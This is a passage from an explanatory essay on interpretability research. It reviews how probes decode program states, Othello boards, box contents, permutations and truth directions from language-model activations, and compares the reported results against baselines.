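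Only the larger probe beats the baseline, and only at two operations, by 1.7 points. But the baseline has an advantage, because it starts from the true state while the probe has to recover everything from the activations. So the result is some evidence that the activations contain information about operations the model has not yet written. Part of that information may come from the final grids in the prompt, which show where the robot will end up.

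### Giving the operations new meanings

The activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far. A probe trained on the correct states could then learn to run the operations itself. The large gap between the linear probe and the probe with two hidden layers makes this a serious worry. A control task with random labels wouldn't rule this out, because no rule connects those labels to the operations, so even a probe that could run programs would fail at that task.

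Jin and Rinard's answer was to change what the operations mean:

1. Keep the programs and the activations exactly as they are.
2. Assign new meanings to the operations and run the same programs again from the same starting grids.
3. Train new probes to predict the new states from the old activations.
4. Compare their scores with those of the original probes.

They tried two sets of new meanings. "Flip" swaps left and right. "Adversarial" changes every operation, so that `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` turns it left and `turnLeft` turns it right, while the two marker operations also become turns. Here is what happens to a robot that starts facing north with no obstacles nearby:

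| Operation | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turns to face east | turns to face west | moves one square north |
| `move` | moves one square east | moves one square west | turns to face west |
| `turnLeft` | turns to face north | turns to face north | turns to face north |

If the activations contained only a list of operations, new probes should be able to learn any of these versions about equally well. They did not:

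| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The smaller drop for "flip" also makes sense if the activations contain the original state, because the flipped path mirrors the original path away from obstacles. So the test is evidence against the idea that the activations hold only a list and the probe computes the state from it.

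A probe with two hidden layers still scored 76.1 under meanings the model was not trained on, so this result doesn't show that the probe contributes little. The 6.2-point difference also doesn't measure how much the model contributes, since the new probe may have derived part of the new state from the original one.

Another complication is that the final grids in the prompt come from running programs under the original meanings, so they help a probe for the original states more than one for the new states. Jin and Rinard removed this advantage in a further experiment by blanking out the final grids and giving the model ready-made programs. For the state before the upcoming operation, the linear probe's lead over "flip" shrank from 4.5 points to 0.7, but its lead over "adversarial" hardly changed, from 9.7 to 9.1. The final grids may therefore explain much of the lead over "flip", but not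 the lead over "adversarial".

The gaps were close to zero in the third quarter of training, when the programs were already varied, and opened up later, as the model learned to write correct programs. This suggests that the adversarial meanings aren't just harder to learn. I find this the most convincing part of the evidence, although the programs also changed over that period. Jin and Rinard's method, which they call an intervention, changes the labels but not the model's computation, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the state it represents.

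### Probes on coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase over many steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) probed two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as they attempted 1,231 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. The 22,714 runs had a median of 52 steps but only two edits. "State" here means the condition of the code, such as whether it passes its tests, not the values of variables while it runs.

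The researchers evaluated the code after every edit, and each label applied until the next edit. They then trained linear probes on the activations at tokens that the agent wrote, keeping all runs of a task in either the training or the test data. These are the AUROCs at the best of five layers:

| Property of the code | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
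| Passes all the tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Probes trained on randomly permuted labels scored about 0.50. This is a useful check for errors in the procedure, but it gives little evidence about what the real probes detect, because a probe can't predict random labels on new tasks whatever the activations contain.

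Transfer between the benchmarks is more informative. The Qwen probe for passing all tests scored 0.77 when trained on Verified and tested on Pro, and 0.78 in the other direction. The Laguna probe scored 0.65 and 0.67. The probes for parsing fell to near chance, perhaps because over 92 per cent of the labels in Verified were positive.

Silva and colleagues also trained separate probes to predict the label up to 50 steps later. For probes on Laguna that predicted whether the code passes all tests, the AUROC on Verified fell from about 0.77 for the current code to 0.55 at 25 steps and 0.52 at 50. On Pro it fell from 0.82 to 0.65 and then 0.60. They conclude that agents represent properties of code up to roughly 25 steps before writing it.

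At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Labels change only when the agent edits the code, and edits are rare, so the label in 25 steps will often be the same as the current one. A probe that detected only the current condition of the code would therefore predict future labels better than chance. A comparison with Jin and Rinard's baseline, which copies the current state, would test this explanation, but Silva and colleagues compare their future predictions only with chance.

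Task difficulty could also raise the probes' accuracy. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe on a small Qwen model could predict whether its solution would be correct from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Prompt length alone was a much worse predictor. There is no program to represent at that point, so the probe may be detecting how hard the task looks. Using different tasks for training and testing stops a probe from memorising tasks, but the signs that a task is easy can carry over to new tasks.

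Progress through the task may matter even more. Each task starts with code that fails some tests, so no token before the first edit can have the label "passes all the tests". If 40 per cent of tokens came before the first edit and half of the rest had a positive label, a probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything would reach an AUROC of 0.79. The same problem affects the labels for fixing and breaking tests, which are also negative at the start by definition. This might explain why Laguna's score on Pro was higher in the experiment on future labels (0.82 against 0.73). That experiment left out the last 50 steps of each run, so it probably kept a larger share of tokens from before the first edit.

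Agents also read test results as they work, so a probe could pick up the word "passed". Transfer between benchmarks doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because both benchmarks involve difficulty, progress and test results.

The data would allow a better test, because most tasks have up to ten runs. One could compare runs of the same task after the same number of edits, before the agent has seen any test results, and check whether the probe separates working code from broken code. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) made a similar comparison with much older and smaller models. It used 550 accepted and 384 rejected solutions to one simple contest problem, which held the task constant. The probes were barely better than a baseline that counted words.

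Silva and colleagues found that activations help to predict whether an agent's code works, which could be useful for monitoring. They acknowledge that they have not shown that agents use this information. Their results are weak evidence that the agent represents how the code behaves.

### Connecting names to operations

Karel programs have no variables, and a probe might predict test results without tracking variables. But to execute `a = b * 2`, a model has to connect the name `b` with the operator `*`. Troshin and Chirkova's probes could detect whether a variable was in scope and whether one variable's value came from another, and they did clearly better than simple baselines on both tasks.

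In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) looked for limits in what code models learn. They studied models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters and divided the tokens of Python programs into identifiers, such as variable names, and syntactic tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets. They compared the models' attention with the relations in each program's syntax tree, which records how its parts fit together. Attention reflected many relations among identifiers and among syntactic tokens, but few between the two groups. In `if ignore is None`, for example, an attention head in the model CodeBERT linked `if` to `is` but not to `ignore`.

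The evidence from activations is less clear. Anand and colleagues clustered pairs of activations and used the clusters to classify new pairs, which avoids training a probe. In one test they predicted how far apart two tokens are in the syntax tree, with five possible distances. For CodeT5, accuracy ranged from 83 per cent at the shortest distance to 60 per cent at the longest when they paired keywords with any token, and from 78 to 48 per cent when they paired keywords only with identifiers. For the related 220-million-parameter CodeT5+, accuracy was slightly higher with identifiers at the shorter distances. So the activations contain information about how keywords relate to identifiers, though often less than about how keywords relate to tokens in general. Anand and colleagues conclude that the models can't work out which path a program will take, but these results don't support a conclusion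 that strong.

Later tests cover only part of the question. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same clustering method to two small models, one of which was not a transformer, but did not apply it to large current models. Yin and colleagues probed newer code models for the syntactic category of individual tokens, which doesn't test relations between tokens.

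Vasson and colleagues provide the closest evidence for later models, from experiments on variables' roles in Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 models. Whether a variable keeps the best value so far depends on both its name and the operations around it. At the variable's own token, probes hardly distinguished programs with a role from edited versions without it, ranking 50 to 59 per cent of pairs correctly, but this rose to 79 to 92 per cent at the end of the statement. This suggests that the models combine names and operations once both have appeared. However, at a fixed cut-off, the probes still wrongly assigned the role to about 70 per cent of the edited programs.

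### Decoding the values of Python variables

None of these experiments decodes an actual value, such as the 14 in the three-line program. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, did this for short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. They trained a linear probe on each layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to predict the answer from the last token of the prompt. They also patched the activation from each layer into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, to see whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it.

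On average, the probe first gave the right digit 10.7 layers before the first layer where both methods did. The definition exaggerates this delay, because the delay can never be negative and a probe choosing among ten digits will sometimes be right early by luck. The main findings still held when the researchers required correct answers at two or three layers in a row.

They also looked at programs for which the probe found the answer but patching never confirmed it. They took the activation from the layer where the probe first succeeded and inserted it into the last few layers. The model then gave the right answer in 22 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the type of program, so later layers can use at least some of the information that the probe finds. This result covers only the program's final answer, not the states that lead up to it.

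In ordinary code, the final value of a variable is often visible in the text. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran real Python programs, recorded a variable's final value, and probed four code models for it, focusing on cases the models got wrong. Guessing among the values in the prompt would be right about 31 per cent of the time, and the probes were right only 0.9 to 1.2 times as often. In another test, a function's input could be decoded from the activations at 12.7 to 16.0 times the chance rate, but its computed output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times. That test had at most 12 wrong answers per model, too few to show that the output was missing from the activations.

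By contrast, when the final value did not appear in the program's text, probes on six models recovered it from trials the model got wrong at 5.8 to 9.3 times the rate of guessing. But the probes never did better than reading the value from the model's own output scores, which often ranked the right value second. Ravulapalli and Chadha recommend using values that are absent from the prompt, collecting enough errors, and comparing the probe with the output scores. In the three-line program, the value of `a` after line 3 would be a suitable target, but its value after line 1 would not, because a probe could find the 3 just by detecting the digit in the text.

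## Whether models update a state step by step

Suppose a model reads the lines `a = 3`, `b = a + 4` and `a = b * 2`, and then has to predict the output of `print(b)`. It could maintain a state, updating the variables' values after each line. Or it could wait until it reads `print(b)` and only then gather the lines that matter for `b`. Both methods give 7, and a probe at the last token could find the 7 either way.

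Transformers are badly suited to the first method. At any token, a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed there. If the state after line 1 is complete only at layer 4, and the state after line 2 builds on it, the second state can't be complete before layer 5, nor the third before layer 6. A long program would need more layers than the model has. A model can avoid this limit by writing intermediate results out as text, which later tokens can read from the first layer on. The experiments below concern models that don't write out intermediate results.

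### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that a model represents a changing state comes from the game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not directly which player holds them.

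In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million such lists, generated by playing random legal moves. The model never saw a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version whose training games used only three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

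The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent they got wrong on a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25 per cent on the random network.

To test whether the model uses the board, the researchers altered the activations at the latest move until the probe's output changed for one square, such as from a white disc to a black one. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit also worked for boards that can't arise in any legal game, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This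 is strong evidence that the predictions depend on something like a board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. When they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, the accuracy of linear probes at the best layer rose from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent.

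This happens because a disc's colour is the product $mt$, where $m$ is 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and $t$ is 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The product is 1 for black and −1 for white. As with the quotation marks and conversion calls earlier, no linear probe can classify all four combinations of $m$ and $t$ correctly, but a probe with a hidden layer can, by computing the product. So when a linear probe fails, the model may still represent a closely related property linearly.

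The new directions also made editing simpler. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer to change a disc's owner, errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. *MetaOthello* (2026) made similar edits in models trained on several versions of the rules. Sometimes a probe for one version could be used to edit boards in another about as well as that version's own probe.

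The probes can get some of their accuracy without any knowledge of flips, because a disc may well still belong to the player who placed it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with summaries of the moves that ignore flips. In this comparison, the evidence that the model represents a real board is strongest with the relative labels.

### A board built from many local rules

The edits don't show that Othello-GPT updates its board from one move to the next. The researchers changed the activations at the latest move and examined only the prediction that followed. If the model built each board from the previous one, an edit at move 20 should also affect the boards it computes at later moves.

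The network's depth is also evidence against step-by-step updating. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can decode the board even from a one-layer Othello-GPT, which has too few layers for a series of updates.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, suggest that the model combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is wrong if one of the discs in between did not belong to the opponent, but later layers usually correct the mistake. They also found 610 neurons that each detect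 patterns of discs that make one particular move legal.

Rules of this kind describe a good part of the network. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, with the board state as input. The trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then ablated the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal. Outside the centre, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal.

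One reader of Lin and colleagues' post objected that any program for checking legal moves would look like a collection of local checks if all the checks ran at once. The objection is fair, and Lin and colleagues don't rule out that the model has also learned a single compact algorithm. But even that algorithm would work out each board largely afresh from the list of moves, rather than updating the finished previous board step by step.

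The model doesn't always seem to need the full board either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves increasingly appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the board still worked in this part of the game, so the model probably works out legal moves in several ways at once. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. In other game-playing models, the board may matter less. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports only a weak causal link between the board a probe decodes and the moves the model predicts.

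### Seven boxes and one question

Othello-GPT needs the board after every move, because the next legal moves depend on it. A model that reads ordinary text often can't know which facts it will need until a question arrives. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied this situation with short texts about objects in seven boxes. Here is a version with three:

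| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2. | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents. A model that maintained a state would represent the contents of every box, while one that gathers information on demand would need to retrieve only the contents of Box 1.

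Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activation at the final "the" in CodeLlama-13B. One set predicted which box, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. For objects that the text had mentioned, its accuracy was below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. A second set predicted only whether each object was in the queried box, and its accuracy was nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5. If chance is rescaled to 0 and perfect accuracy to 1, the first set scored at most about 0.2 and the second about 0.8. A third set identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the activation contained information about objects outside the queried box, but little about which box held each one. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

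By the final token, the question has already named one box, and the model no longer has to track the others. So the researchers also probed the box numbers within each operation, where the model might keep a running record of that box's contents. These probes found only 29 per cent of the objects in the box, and only 13 per cent of the objects they reported were really there. At the final "the", the figures were 63 and 57 per cent. The model therefore seems to assemble the contents of the queried box only after the question.

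The models' poor performance weakens this evidence. Even when the queried box wasn't empty, CodeLlama-13B listed its exact contents in at most 29 per cent of cases, depending on the number of changes to that box. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 26 to 56 per cent of cases in the format used for probing, but in 57 to 91 per cent when the prompt included two worked examples. The probes are worth repeating with those examples, since a model that often fails may lack a state that a more successful one has.

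### Updating across layers

The model could still update the queried box step by step after the question, with each layer or group of layers applying one operation. In the example, the contents of Box 1 change from "peach" to "peach, watch" and then to "peach, watch, apple". If the final token's representation went through these states in order, a probe for "peach" alone should do best in early layers, a probe for "peach, watch" in later layers, and a probe for the final contents in still later ones.

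If the model instead combines all the operations at once, probes for the earlier states should do better than chance only in the layers where the probe for the final state does, and with lower accuracy. They should still beat chance there because the earlier states' contents overlap with the final ones. Tang and colleagues found this pattern in both CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They included only examples that the models answered correctly, so the models' frequent mistakes can't explain it.

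### A removal tag that ignores the box

If the model combines the operations at the end, it needs a way to leave out objects that the text has removed. Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a removal sentence. Adding the sentence lowered the removed object relative to other objects in the model's ranking of possible next words. The effect was weaker but still present when the object was removed from a different box than the one in the question.

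The model seems to attach a tag meaning "removed" to the object without recording which box the removal applies to. Probes could decode whether an object had been removed from a box at both the object's name and the box number. When the researchers erased the signal the probes had detected at the object's name, the removed object reappeared in the answer. Erasing it at the box number did not have this effect, even though the probes did better there.

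In the original benchmark, each object appears in only one box, so a global tag gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations:

- **Wrong box:** the hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0. The hat should stay in Box 3.
- **Two of a kind:** there is a pill in each of two boxes, and the text removes one of them. The other should stay.
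- **Put back:** the text removes the peach from one box and then puts it into another. The peach should be in the second box.

They wrote 300 texts for each situation and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out. They then tried to repair these failures by erasing the tag at the object's name in the removal sentence. The table gives percentages, with the repair rates for the best single layer:

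| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: failures | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84 | 66 | 49 | 59 |
| Two of a kind | 56 | 73 | 27 | 74 |
| Put back | 62 | 24 | 1 | 50 |

The wrong-box instruction is odd and could confuse a model for other reasons, but the repairs suggest that the tag causes many of the failures. Choosing the best layer somewhat inflates the repair rates. In the put-back test, erasing the tag helped CodeLlama-13B much less, perhaps because the model also has to work out which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed this test, so it can't be relying only on a global tag. Its repair rate on this test is based on only about three failures.

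Experiments on swaps also suggest that models do much of the computation after the question. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave Gemma and Llama models texts in which Box R holds a rabbit and Box S a sock, followed by an instruction to swap their contents. Activation patching indicated that information about the sock came straight from its original mention, and patching the final colon before the answer had a stronger effect than patching the end of the swap sentence. A model with a complete updated state would have connected Box R with the sock as soon as it had read the instruction. These models seem instead to retain which boxes were swapped and use that to find the object when the question comes.

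### Permutations that combine in pairs

However, models can learn to combine changes across layers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on permutations, or rearrangements, of three or five objects. The models received a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements and had to give the resulting order after each one. Most of the analysis used Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

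A rearrangement can be combined with the next one before anyone knows where the objects are. Suppose the first action swaps the first two objects and the second swaps the last two. ABC becomes BAC and then BCA, so together the two actions move the first object to the end, whatever it is. Since

$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

one layer can combine neighbouring pairs, the next can combine the results into groups of four, and so on. Eight actions need three layers and 100 actions need seven, whereas applying them one at a time would take about as many layers as there are actions.

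The models' activations fitted this method. The share of final orders that a linear probe could decode grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the number of actions it covers. In patching experiments, the early part of the sequence that no longer mattered was longer at later layers. Some models also used a shortcut. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. These models generally did worse on longer sequences.

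Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of left-to-right simulation. They note that their tests could rule out some methods but could not prove that a model uses a particular one. If they are right about the method, the intermediate activations represent changes, such as "move the first object to the end", rather than earlier orders such as BAC.

### Why naming the object may matter

Tang and colleagues suggest that their models behave differently because the texts name every object they move. A model can locate the apple from the last sentence that mentions it. The apple is wherever that sentence puts or moves it, or in no box if the sentence removes it. The same works for the watch and the jar, so a model can answer without computing the intermediate contents of a box. An instruction such as "swap the first two objects" doesn't name the objects it moves. Its effect on A depends on where A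 is at that point, so a model has to combine the instructions in order.

Models may look up earlier tokens instead of updating a state step by step because they are good at lookup. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that attention retrieves past tokens very effectively, while even simple state tracking in transformers can be unreliable.

Naming may not be the whole explanation. Oh and Demberg's swap instruction named only the boxes, and the models still did much of the work after the question, although their texts contained only one or two swaps. The models' training also differed. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to give the full order after every action, so putting off the work until a question had no benefit. Othello-GPT also has to give an answer after every move. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could train one group of models to report all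 the boxes after every operation and another to answer only a final question, testing each group with texts that name the objects and texts that don't.

### Learning a new task from the same state

Another way to look for a state is to test whether a model relies on it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call this an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes discussed so far, it trains the model itself. For Othello, it works like this:

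1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small set of games with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels and compare the predictions across all the runs.

Two games can reach the same board by different moves. If the model learns in terms of boards, it should give both games the same prediction in every run. Games that end in different boards should often get different predictions. With $\hat m(x)$ for the prediction on game $x$ and $\phi(x)$ for its board, the two measures are

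$$R = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$D = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

Both are needed, because a model that always predicts 0 would get a perfect $R$ without distinguishing any boards.

Vafa and colleagues also used a simpler task, in which an agent moves left and right along a line of five positions. These are some of their scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

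| Network | Task | Same state ($R$) | Different states ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pretrained | line | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | line | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, pretrained | Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

An LSTM, an older kind of network that passes a running state from each token to the next, did much better than the transformer on the line task. For Othello, pretraining on games didn't make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and it made different boards harder to tell apart.

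The pretrained models seem to group boards by their legal moves. They made more similar predictions for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong in places but still had the right set of legal moves.

This result is compatible with the editing experiments. A model could compute a board in its middle layers and use it to find the legal moves. A small amount of fine-tuning might then rely mainly on the legal moves, because the last layers represent those. The inductive bias test measures which information a model most readily uses when fine-tuned. A low score therefore shows that we can't assume a model will use a decodable state for other purposes, but the board may still be present.

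### What a decodable answer implies

If a probe can read the contents of Box 1 from the activations at a token after a question about Box 1, those activations contain the answer. This doesn't show that activations before the question contained it, that the activations at this token also contain the contents of Box 2, or that the model ever represented the earlier contents of Box 1. A probe that reads several tokens needs extra care, because it can combine the operations itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) therefore distinguishes between information a decoder can read from a single hidden state and information it pieces together across sentences.

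Evidence that a model stores a state has to come from its activations before it reads the question. The state should be decodable there whatever the question is, and later steps should build on it. Jin and Rinard could decode the robot's position after each operation, but they did not edit it to see whether later positions changed too.

A small addition to the program at the start of this section would allow such a test. The line `c = 5` would follow the other three, and the program would end with `d = b + 1` and `print(d)`. The experimenter would then patch the activations at `c = 5` with those from a program that begins with `a = 6`, in which `b` is 10. If the model stores the value of `b` at `c = 5` and uses that stored value to compute later lines, it should predict 11. If it uses the value from the line that defines `b`, it should still predict 8, even if a probe can decode the new value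 of `b` at `c = 5`.

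## One direction for truth or many

A program's text determines its state, but the truth of "The city of Paris is in France" depends on the world. A model can only compare the sentence with what it learned in training. Truth is still a hidden abstraction, because true and false statements can have the same length and grammar and nearly the same words.

A network trained to predict text might represent truth because true statements tend to appear together, so a text that has been accurate so far is more likely to continue accurately. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. The model first memorised individual facts and much later began to separate true from false statements along a line, which improved its predictions.

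### Finding a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in three Llama 2 models. They used simple, undisputed statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers.

To decide which activations to study, Marks and Tegmark gave a model two statements marked TRUE or FALSE and then a third, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", for it to mark. They patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the answer changed when they patched at any of three places: the city's name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt represent the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore looked for truth in the activations at the full stop after the statement.

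*The Geometry of Truth* uses the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements as its truth direction, and recommends it over logistic regression for interventions. Suppose truth adds $(1, 0)$ to an activation and falsehood adds $(-1, 0)$, while the formality of the sentence adds a multiple of $(1, 1)$ that varies widely but has the same average in both classes. Logistic regression finds the direction $(1, -1)$, which cancels formality and classifies every statement correctly. But adding $(1, -1)$ to an activation raises truth by 2 and also lowers formality by 1. Adding the difference of means, $(2, 0)$, changes only truth.

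In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly, which shared vocabulary can't explain. To check whether the probes merely detect plausible text, Marks and Tegmark trained new ones on non-factual text with a probable or improbable last word. These new probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on some collections where the two conflict. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

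For the intervention, Marks and Tegmark had the models mark Spanish statements as TRUE or FALSE. They added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured the effect by

$$E = \frac{d_{\text{after}} - d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}} - d_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $d$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", computed separately for true statements, false statements, and false statements after the intervention. An effect of 1 means the intervention makes the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The effect for true statements is defined the same way, with true and false swapped.

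| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

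A direction learned from cities thus changes the models' answers about Spanish words. However, the direction for probable text in the last row had much of the same effect, despite being a poor guide to truth. The models also answered only TRUE or FALSE, so a direction that simply favours answering "TRUE" would do well on half of the test, much like the features that Tiwari and colleagues ablated.

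### The word "not"

Earlier truth probes had a more basic problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a set of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced, using a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. The training statements covered animals, cities, chemical elements and other subjects, and contained few negations. The test included negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the accuracies in per cent, as ranges over three late layers:

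| Subject | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

The broader training included both the affirmative version of every test statement and negated statements about the other subject. Even so, the probes did little better than guessing.

An accuracy of 37 per cent suggests that the probes partly detect a feature whose relation to truth reverses when a sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that this feature is how closely the things named in the sentence are associated. Paris and France are as closely associated in the false sentence "Paris is not in France" as in the true sentence "Paris is in France".

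*Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation with results from two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. It measures sensitivity by $d'$, the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of true and false statements, which is negative when false statements score higher. Before fine-tuning, a probe trained on simple statements had a $d'$ of −1.28 on negated statements in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the values were 0.69 and 3.05. Even before fine-tuning, other probes could decode the truth of negated statements perfectly, so the information was present in a different direction. Apertus's own answers also ranked negated statements in the wrong order, as they would if the model answered by association. The researchers did not test whether its answers followed the association direction statement by statement.

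### Four points in a plane

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that two directions are enough to explain the failure. As *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes the proposal, one direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other, the polarity direction, also separates them, but true statements fall on one side when they are affirmative and on the opposite side when they are negated.

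Here is an example with invented coordinates. The last column gives the score from a probe that was trained only on affirmative statements and learned the difference between the first two rows, $(2, 4)$.

| Statement | True? | Truth coordinate | Polarity coordinate | Score from the affirmative probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | −1 | −2 | −10 |
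| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | −1 | 2 | 6 |

The probe ranks the affirmative statements correctly and the negated ones in reverse. The negated statements alone would give the direction $(2, -4)$. Adding the two directions gives $(4, 0)$, which separates true from false in all four rows. Subtracting them gives the polarity direction, $(0, 8)$.

In these sentences, the polarity coordinate is positive whenever the city and the country match, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Truth depends on the combination of match and negation, just as a disc's colour in Othello depends on the combination of its owner and whose turn it is. If the activations contained only match and negation separately, no linear probe could classify all four statements correctly. A truth coordinate that works in every row is therefore evidence that the model has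 combined them.

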